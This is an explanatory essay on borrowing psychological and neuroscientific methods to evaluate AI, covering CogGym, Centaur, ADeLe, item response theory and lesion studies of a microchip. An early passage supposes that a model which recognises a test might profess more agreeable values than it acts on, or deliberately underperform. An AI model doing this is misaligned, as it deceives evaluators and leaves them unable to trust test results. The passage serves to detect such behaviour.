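Even if a test has the right questions, its scores depend on how the subject approaches it. The people whose scores set the standard for an IQ test mostly tried their best, had not seen the questions and had no special reason to behave differently during a test. Psychologists know that these conditions sometimes fail to hold for people, but they can fail for AI in less familiar ways.

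It is difficult to tell how much effort a model is making. When leading models did badly on early versions of Turn Bench, zxsimon wondered whether they were choosing bad moves to entertain the user. There are also popular reports that models do better when told something terrible will happen if they fail. zxsimon suggests treating a score as the product of the model's ability and how well the prompt brings it out. One prompt can't separate the two, so a tester should try many and report the range of results. A low score under every sensible prompt is much stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability than a low score under a single prompt.

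Publishers of intelligence tests try to keep their questions secret, but well-known tests and discussions of them still end up online. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones, and Burnell and colleagues prefer questions that nobody has published. Even when the questions are secret, a company can train its models on the same type of task, while the human sample has usually had no such practice.

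The third assumption fails if a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models had been asked to look for tests, so these results don't show how often they notice one unprompted. But models can recognise a familiar test without being asked. Gemini 3 Deep Think in effect did so when it used ARC's colour code for a puzzle that never mentioned ARC.

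A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when it changes the model's answers. The model may have little to gain from answering a maths problem differently, but if it has learned what evaluators like to see, it could claim more agreeable values on a questionnaire than the ones it acts on elsewhere. It could also underperform on purpose if a high score had consequences it had learned to avoid. Testers can look for this by presenting the same problem once as an exam and once as an ordinary user request. If the results differ, the exam score is a poor guide to how the model will behave in actual use.

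## CogGym, Centaur and the pattern of human answers

Researchers can also use human experiments to test whether a model answers as people do, correctly or not. Many questions that interest psychologists have no correct answer. For example, if two drivers cause an accident, people blame each to some degree, and the blame shifts in regular ways when the details of the story change. A model resembles people in how they assign blame if its ratings rise and fall with the same details.

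*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 258 experiments from 100 published papers, on topics such as moral judgment, causation, physical reasoning and theory of mind. It tested 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026.

### One specification for people and models

Turning an experiment into a prompt can change it, for instance by dropping an instruction or altering the rating scale. CogGym therefore stores each experiment as a single specification containing the instructions, items, answer options and original human data. Software uses this specification to generate both a web page for human participants and a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the specification, and a researcher compares the result with the original experiment and asks for corrections. The format can't yet handle repeated games or tasks in which the next item depends on the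 last answer.

For each experiment, Wu and colleagues averaged people's answers to each item and averaged ten runs of the model. They then calculated R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Here h is the human average for an item, m is the model's average, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages of h and m over all items. For multiple-choice questions, h is the share of people who chose each option, and m is the share of model runs that chose it. In this made-up example, people and three models rate how much each of four drivers is to blame, from 0 to 100.

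| Driver | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 65 | 80 | 20 |
| **R²** | | **1.00** | **0.64** | **1.00** |

People's ratings differ from their average by −30, −10, 10 and 30, and Model B's differ from their own average by −30, 10, −10 and 30. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 1,600. Dividing that by the bottom of the fraction, 2,000, gives an r of 0.8, so R² is 0.64.

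Model A gets a perfect score although it rates every driver between 50 and 65, because R² depends only on the pattern of the ratings. Model C also gets a perfect score, although it blames the drivers in the opposite order, because squaring the correlation removes its minus sign. A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but R² would not reveal it.

### How closely people match people

A second group of people would not give exactly the same average answers as the first. Wu and colleagues estimated how close the averages would be by repeatedly splitting an experiment's participants into two random halves and correlating the halves' averages. Averages from half a group are noisier than those from the whole group, so they adjusted the correlation, r, with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.93, the adjusted correlation is 0.96 and its square, R², is 0.93.

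| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People compared with people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The last row is roughly the highest fit any model could be expected to reach, because no model can predict the chance differences between one group of people and the next. In practice the limit may be lower. Wu and colleagues reran 15 of the experiments with new participants, whose average answers fitted the original averages with a mean R² of 0.84. Gemini's mean R² was 0.62, and in three of the 15 experiments it fitted the original data better than the new participants did.

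Gemini's average R² of 0.43 on video experiments is doubtful. The paper reports an R² of 0.23 for the 62 video experiments with enough data to estimate reliability. If Gemini has results for all 85 video experiments, its average on the other 23 would have to be about 0.97, which is implausibly high.

Larger models matched human answers more closely. Among models with public weights, newer ones did not match them significantly better on text or images once the researchers controlled for size. Progress was much slower than on benchmarks of mathematics, coding and science, where scores rose almost to the maximum over the same two years. Wu and colleagues suggest that training works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a judgment of blame.

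### Different ways to disagree with people

A low R² doesn't show whether the model or people are reasoning better. Wu and colleagues print several items on which leading models disagreed with most people, and the disagreements are of very different kinds.

In one problem, a hidden program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether it is likely to produce 41. Only 2 of 11 people said yes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes every time, for the good reason that all the numbers are odd. People seem to have given some weight to other patterns, such as the first three numbers all being in the teens or thirties.

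In another item, Fred says his new laptop cost $51. People put only about 19% of their probability on that price and spread the rest over prices up to about $1,000, presumably because they doubted he meant it literally. Gemini put 100% on $51. The third item shows an object draped in a cloth. Almost everyone recognized it as a bicycle, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 wrongly chose a table every time.

Wu and colleagues doubt that better reasoning explains why models fit human answers poorly. Only 11 of the experiments had accuracy scores, and on those people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's answers also tended to fit people's better in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This is reasonable evidence about those 11 experiments, but most of the others have no answer key, so differences in accuracy can't explain the disagreements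 there.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Most of the models in CogGym are assistants, which companies train to give helpful and correct answers. Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people will do in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a collection of experiments called Psych-101 (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). The collection contains 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each person's session is written out as text, with the instructions first and then, trial by trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened. The training rewarded Centaur only for predicting the key presses.

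Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored its predictions by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Centaur's average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. The table converts their other results in the same way. The specialized models are formulas that psychologists devised for particular kinds of tasks.

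| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The structure (three options instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialized model did in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make its own choices. In a task with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar machine to a similar extent.

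Centaur's developers call it a foundation model of human cognition and a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They say the next task is to turn it into such a theory.

### Taking the task away

Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could still beat specialized models when it saw only a person's earlier choices and nothing about the task. If Centaur predicts choices by modelling how people think about a task, it should do badly without that information. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use these patterns without knowing what the choices were about.

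In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, pressing I to accept a tree and J to reject it. Given only the sequence of key presses, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four tasks. Given the trials without the instructions, it beat them on all four.

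It also beat them on all four tasks when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. But Centaur had to predict a participant's choices, and the transcript soon shows the participant pressing other keys too. A person predicting the next key would also ignore the order, so this condition is weak evidence about understanding. Centaur's results with only the key presses are better evidence of a shortcut. But it predicted choices best with the full text in all four tasks, so it was using more than the shortcut.

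In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) applied the same idea to 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained after each change to the text. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of it. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what people saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the models did slightly worse than guessing. The models did even worse when the text included only people's earlier choices.

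This is strong evidence against the claim that such models generally need only the earlier choices, though Xie and Zhu's result may well hold for the tasks they tested. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model that only lacked information could still guess, so doing worse than guessing suggests that the strange wording also misled it.

Another result from Oh and Gobet's study doesn't have this problem. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the earlier trials carries no information. Shuffling those trials hardly changed the models' predictions. Shuffling did change the predictions in another experiment, where each offer of money depends on the person's previous answer.

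### A good fit from a different process

A model could use all the right information and still work quite differently from a person. Psych-101 includes tests in which people repeat lists of digits, so Centaur was trained on many examples of people forgetting. But the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people recall about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers's group argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that even good predictions would not amount to an explanation.

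Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from the start, because the model receives the person's real choice after each prediction, which keeps its errors from building up. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. When Centaur sorted the cards itself, it stuck to outdated rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do. It also predicted people's choices less well than a specialized model.

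In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like answers, an inference they call the ascription fallacy. The dispute over theory of mind was about the same distinction between behaviour and computation. Their framework, LAPITHS, also rates how closely a system's structure matches what is known about the mind and how general the system is.

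Their experiment used the two-step task, in which a player chooses a vehicle, such as a spaceship or magic carpet, that usually leads to a certain place, and then makes a second choice there that may win a reward. The choices show whether the player plans ahead or repeats whatever won a reward last time. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task without training them on people's choices, and some predicted those choices about as well as Centaur did. Models without that training also matched human brain scans well, though Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur's match to such scans as a sign of its likeness to people.

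So on this task, a close fit is poor evidence of anything special to Centaur, let alone of a human-like process. It also doesn't prove that Centaur works differently from people. The evidence for that difference comes from cases like the 256 digits, where Centaur's process and the human one lead to different behaviour.

When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's study. But many of them later co-wrote *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which bears on the worry that Centaur merely learned the quirks of its training data. The paper tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, a collection 3.5 times as large as that training data, and found that fine-tuning still improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on average. *Cross-Centaur*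 (2026), which tests a successor, confirms that such gains are smaller on unfamiliar kinds of task.

In CogGym, Centaur's R² on text was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. This may be partly because CogGym requires answers in a structured data format, while Centaur was trained to predict key presses.

### When likeness to people is the right measure

The Psych-201 study also found that the training that turns ordinary models into assistants made them slightly worse at predicting people, and the loss in reasoning tasks was among the largest. This is probably because models learn common human errors from text, then lose them when companies train them to give correct answers. Losing such an error makes a model less like people but better at reasoning, so likeness to people is the wrong measure for judging whether a system can check a proof or diagnose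 a disease.

Similarity to human answers is the right measure when the model has to stand in for people, for example as a simulated patient for trainee psychiatrists or in a trial run of an experiment. R² isn't enough for this, because it compares only averages. When Wu and colleagues asked Claude Opus the same question repeatedly, its answers varied about 10% as much as people's, so repeated runs can't replace a sample of people. Describing a particular person to the model doesn't solve this, since details such as age and nationality hardly improved predictions of individuals in Psych-201.

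An assistant, by contrast, should be able to predict how people will take a remark like Fred's, but its own interpretation doesn't have to match theirs. Wu and colleagues measured this ability separately by asking models to estimate how a group of people would answer. Gemini could evidently predict human answers better than its own answers suggested. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, its estimates for the text experiments had a median distance of 0.11 from people's actual answers, compared with 0.29 for its own repeated answers.

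A model that predicts people's behaviour well can also help psychologists improve their theories, even if it explains nothing itself. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how much of that behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see what a theory is missing.

In one example from the *Nature* paper, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people were picking the product with more positive ratings and using the best expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the theories in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A formula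 that always weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and a psychologist can read it. Binz and colleagues didn't need to know how Centaur made its predictions to find this formula.

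## ADeLe and the prediction of success from task demands

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is a method for predicting whether an AI system will answer a particular question correctly, even if that kind of task is new to the evaluation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. An average score is little help with such predictions. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on the competition maths benchmark AIME, but that figure doesn't distinguish the easiest question from the hardest.

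ADeLe describes questions and AI systems on the same scales. A question's demand profile lists how much it requires of each of 18 things, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A system's ability profile lists the level it can handle on each. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with four abilities instead of 18:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
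| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system will probably fail this question because its second ability is two levels too low. The comparison also suggests that raising the third ability from 4 to 5 would not help, but that raising the second ability, or using a version of the question that demands less of it, would.

### Rating 16,108 questions

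Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, abstraction, logical reasoning and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two, atypicality and volume, cover other things that make a question hard. Each scale has a rubric that defines it and describes levels from 0 to "5+", with three example questions per level.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives some examples of the levels. For spatial and physical reasoning, copying text between documents is level 0, picturing where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. Most of the knowledge scales run from elementary school at level 1 to graduate education at level 5.

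A question can demand a lot on one scale and nothing on another. The Sally-Anne story might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on consensus ratings. On an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement, the five people averaged 0.83 with each other, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus. GPT-4o therefore applied the rubrics about as consistently as a person would. This agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because there is no independently known level to compare them with.

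The levels are meant to reflect how rare an ability is. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, a group of 10ˡ people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer a question of level *l*. This implies at least a quarter of people could answer a level 1 question, but perhaps only 3 in 100,000 could answer a level 5 question. Later research has tried to anchor the scales to the world's population, but the Policy Lab considers those results too fragile to use. For now, the levels are better read as descriptions of tasks than as facts about how many people can do them.

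### Familiarity, length and guessing

Atypicality is a rating of how unlikely a question is to have appeared in places like websites, textbooks and tests. Zhou and colleagues use it to separate ability from memorized answers. It is only a rough guide to contamination, because GPT-4o rates the questions without access to the other models' training data.

Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to complete the task. Ten easy additions that must all be right leave more chances for error than one, as does a long Tower of Hanoi solution. Rating volume separately keeps this extra difficulty from being mistaken for a demand for quantitative reasoning. On most of the scale, a task one level higher takes about ten times as long, and level 5 starts at 16 hours. In a note urging AI researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team points out that METR's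 time horizon is based on much the same idea, except that METR times people instead of having a model estimate the duration.

Each question also has an unguessability score, which is the chance of getting it wrong by guessing. The score is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for a good open question. According to the ADeLe Team's *ADeLe v1.0* page, a program calculates the score from the number of options, without a rubric. Unguessability describes the question's format, so no ability corresponds to it, but a predictor has to include it to account for correct guesses.

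### From a curve to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of the natural sciences from its success rate at each level of that demand. At each level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, because a question at level 2 for science may be at level 5 for mathematics, and failing it would be weak evidence about the model's knowledge of science. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates and take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

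For Llama 3.1 405B, this leaves 3,785 questions and gives an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. The model should correctly answer about half the questions at that level, more of the easier questions and fewer of the harder ones. Its performance, measured as its average score on these questions, was 62%. If a tester put 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions into the test, performance would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

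ADeLe can misjudge models whose abilities are uneven. The Policy Lab imagines a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. The model will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because its ability in natural sciences is too low. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal sciences, where the demand is highest, and leaves the question out when it scores natural sciences. This is a serious weakness because AI systems often have very uneven abilities.

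Scores above 5 are also doubtful, because the battery has no questions rated above that level. To make the curve come down, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point at level 20, with an assumed success rate of zero, and give it half the total weight. If a model still answers most level 5 questions correctly, its score therefore depends partly on this assumption.

### What 20 benchmarks and 15 models looked like

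A benchmark can fail to measure an ability by requiring too many others, or by covering too few levels of difficulty. Questions from a civil service exam, for example, were supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on several other abilities. TimeQA and TempReason are meant to test reasoning about time, but their questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show where a model's ability ends.

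The ADeLe Team compared what 14 of the benchmarks are claimed to measure with what they do measure. Agreement was highest for SciBench, at 40%, and zero for nine of the 14, including the sets drawn from the LSAT and SAT admissions tests. The percentages are consistent with dividing the number of scales that are both claimed and measured by the number that are claimed, measured or both. A benchmark with zero agreement may still require the abilities it is claimed to measure. For example, it would not count as measuring logic if all its questions required about the same level of logic.

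Zhou and colleagues also profiled 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the best of which was OpenAI's o1. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to write reasoning traces were better, as expected, at logical and quantitative reasoning, but also at abstraction, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, though this last result rests on only about 300 questions. Some of these gains appeared even in a model with only 7 billion weights. Extra size brought diminishing returns, with little improvement between the two largest models in either the Llama or the DeepSeek family.

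Those models are now old. The Policy Lab used scores for 21 models, including newer ones, and found that the best had passed level 5 in all ten groups of abilities. It also estimated the abilities of 13- and 14-year-olds from 183 questions in TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. By mid-2024, AI had overtaken a student at roughly the 80th percentile wherever a comparison was possible. The battery is therefore too easy for the leading systems of late 2026, and it doesn't cover images, tools or long interactive tasks. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second rubric, from level 5 to "10+", for questions that the current one rates 5+.

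### What 88% accuracy means

Microsoft, one of the institutions behind ADeLe, reports on its *ADeLe* page that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figure in the paper's tables is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that GPT-4o answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The 0.88 is also for new questions from familiar tasks, whereas GPT-4o's figure for unfamiliar tasks was 0.85.

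A percentage of correct predictions would be as easy to misread as accuracy on the n-back task. Because o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly, someone who always predicted that it would succeed would be right 84% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using only the 18 demand levels and the unguessability of each question. They compared these predictors with two other kinds that used the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

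| What the predictor had to judge | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels predicted success no better than the fine-tuned Llama, but training the predictor that used them took four seconds on a laptop processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics chip. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On unfamiliar benchmarks, word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because the predictor had learned signs of success that held only in the benchmarks used for training. The chances of success predicted from demand levels on these unfamiliar benchmarks were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

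Predictions worsened most for reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, the current battery should predict even less well for the systems of late 2026, for which even more of its questions are easy.

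Two comparisons in the supplement make the main result look less impressive. In one, a predictor given only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unfamiliar benchmarks, so much of a model's success can be predicted without any information about reasoning or knowledge.

In the other comparison, GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Predictions based on this rating alone had an AUROC of about 0.70 on unfamiliar benchmarks, roughly level with the fine-tuned Llama and not far below the full set of demand levels. Much of ADeLe's success on new benchmarks could therefore come from recognizing which questions are hard. The separate scales improve the prediction somewhat, but they are mainly meant to explain why a question is hard, and AUROC doesn't measure how well they do this.

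### Item response theory

The idea of putting abilities and questions on one scale comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If *a* is 1 and ability is two units higher than difficulty, P is 88%.

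This method estimates every θ, *b* and *a* together from a table of who answered what correctly, without anyone rating the questions, which makes the scores depend on the population. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result, and researchers have to choose a zero point, often the population's average ability. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. If two stronger models join them at 2 and 3, the average rises to 1. Moving the zero point there lowers the middle model's score from 0 to −1, although its answers haven't changed.

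Researchers can undo that shift by subtracting a constant, but a change in *a* is harder to correct. Suppose a chess question separates strong models from weak ones this year, so it gets a high *a* and counts heavily towards ability. If next year's weak models have all trained on chess, the question no longer separates them from the strong ones, its *a* falls, and an old model that answered it correctly gets less credit. The ADeLe Team makes this kind of objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks. The problem matters much less in tests of humans, because human populations change slowly.

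ADeLe avoids the problem by taking difficulty from the rubrics and each model's ability from that model's answers alone, so testing another model doesn't change existing scores. It can also rate the difficulty of a question that nobody has answered, which ordinary item response theory can't do. But its scores still depend on which questions are in the battery. Questions at a given level of logical reasoning, for example, also make other demands, which vary between batteries, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect the curves. The fixed scale also relies on human ideas about what makes a question hard, whereas item response theory would show if models usually answered a supposedly hard question correctly.

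### Working out which ability was missing

A related method, measurement layouts, estimates all of a system's abilities at once. John Burden and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and used it to estimate navigation and visual abilities in Animal-AI, a simulated environment with tests modelled on animal experiments. An agent that fails to fetch a small piece of food from the far side of an arena may not have seen the food, or may not have found the way to it. If the agent also misses small food nearby but fetches large food from far away, poor vision is the better explanation.

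Bayesian inference turns this reasoning into a calculation. It starts with a range of plausible values for each ability, then gives more weight to the combinations of values that make the observed successes and failures more probable. The result for each ability is a range, which stays wide if the tests can't separate that ability from another. ADeLe's single scores don't show this uncertainty.

The calculation needs a rule for how several abilities combine. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare such rules in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. For each demand above zero, they subtract the demand from the ability to get a margin, *m*. They then combine the margins into one number:

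*z* = −(1/τ) ln(average of exp(−τ*m*))

The predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). This formula omits a constant that the full model includes. The setting τ controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. In the example with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and demands (0, 4, 1, 0), only the second and third demands count, and their margins are −2 and 3.

| Rule | *z* | Chance of success |
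|---|---|---|
| Strengths make up for weaknesses (τ near 0) | 0.50 | 62% |
| Weaknesses count more (τ = 1) | −1.31 | 21% |
| Only the weakest ability counts (τ very large) | −2.00 | 12% |

So the predicted failure depends on the assumption that the third ability can't compensate for the second. But one ability can sometimes compensate for another. The Policy Lab gives the example of a question about the distance between two small villages, which a model could calculate from several documents or already know.

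Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1 because that value worked best overall for recovering the known abilities of 20 simulated agents. But these agents followed the same rule as the analysis, so this result doesn't show that real AI systems follow it.

The simulations also showed a problem with measuring each system alone. The method recovered the shape of an agent's profile well but not its overall level, for which the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.12. Estimating one constant for all the agents together raised this correlation to 0.98. However, a system's estimated level can then depend somewhat on which other systems are in the analysis, and ADeLe was meant to avoid that dependence.

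### Matching AI systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues developed their version to help employers decide which work to give to AI. They defined a new set of 18 capabilities, with more emphasis on memory, planning and social skills, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 benchmark questions. The two models' ratings hardly agreed on attention or prospective memory, so they dropped both capabilities. They then merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that required one often required certain others too.

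The six models profiled, all from Google or OpenAI, were relatively strong in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning and integrating information rather than for knowing more.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 workers, each of whom chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, the workers picked five capabilities and divided 100 points among them. A model's suitability for an activity was the average of its capability scores, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and the order of the other models changed little, so the profiles added little to an overall ranking for choosing among these six models. One reason is that workers weighted capabilities similarly across most activities,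 with planning, language and several kinds of memory near the top.

The scores also can't show that a model is good enough for a job, because workers rated how important each capability was, not what level the work required. The researchers recommend using the scores only to decide what to try out, and they have not yet compared them with results from real workplaces. They also did not test the models with the tools that many workplaces would provide. For instance, a program that keeps track of objects could make up for a model's weakness in that area.

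### Does a good prediction explain a failure?

Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks is a demanding standard that few benchmarks have evidence of meeting. Researchers can also compare rival lists of abilities by how well they predict success. Zhou and colleagues tried Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Predictions based on it had an AUROC of 0.66 on familiar tasks, well below ADeLe's 0.84.

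They go further and say that comparing demands with abilities allows *causal* explanation. One reason to doubt this is that the scales overlap. Ratings for abstraction correlated above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales. Six of the 19 measures also predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks almost as well as all 19, with an AUROC of 0.742 instead of 0.747. If questions that require difficult logic usually require abstraction too, a model's failures on them won't show which ability it lacked.

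Using a language model to rate the demands raises another concern, especially when GPT-4o rates questions that it also has to answer. However, ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3, led to predictions about as good as those from GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o was also not noticeably more likely to get a question wrong when its ratings differed from the human consensus. The predictions therefore don't depend on the quirks of one rater, although models trained on similar text may share some rating errors.

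The deeper problem is that the ratings describe what a question demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues note that human programmers rely heavily on planning, while an AI system may write the same program using patterns from its training data. A demand profile of the sums von Osten gave Hans would have listed arithmetic, and an ability score based on Hans's answers would have predicted his performance at the next exhibition very well. The prediction would have failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because no arithmetic scale accounts for what the questioner knows.

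A more direct test would use pairs of questions that differ in only one demand. The explanation would be much more credible if a model's success dropped at the level its profile predicts, and if changes in other demands within its abilities had little effect. The current battery is poorly suited to this test because few of its questions involve only one kind of demand. Zhou and colleagues want to add more questions of this kind.

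## Lesions, localisers and other methods from neuroscience

Evaluators can also look for an ability inside the system, as neuroscientists do when they record from parts of a brain or study the effects of damage. These methods are hard to check on brains, because nobody knows in detail how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried them on a computer chip, which engineers understand completely.

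### Three video games on one chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed it through a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) and their connections accurately enough to simulate the chip running games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

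The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that make other parts act, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. A good method should lead a researcher towards this description.

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but no transistor is specialized for a game. Each contributes to a simple operation, such as addition, that the game happened to need.

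Other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading.

| Method | What it found | Why this doesn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves, which plot a part's activity against something outside it | Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn | These transistors have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations | Most pairs of transistors seemed nearly unrelated, but the chip as a whole was strongly coordinated | Brains show the same pattern, so it says little about what either one computes |
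| Average activity of a region | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which checks whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real connections, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | It missed others, such as from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall |
| Dimensionality reduction, which summarizes all the activity as a few patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Knowing that these signals exist doesn't reveal how the chip processes an instruction |

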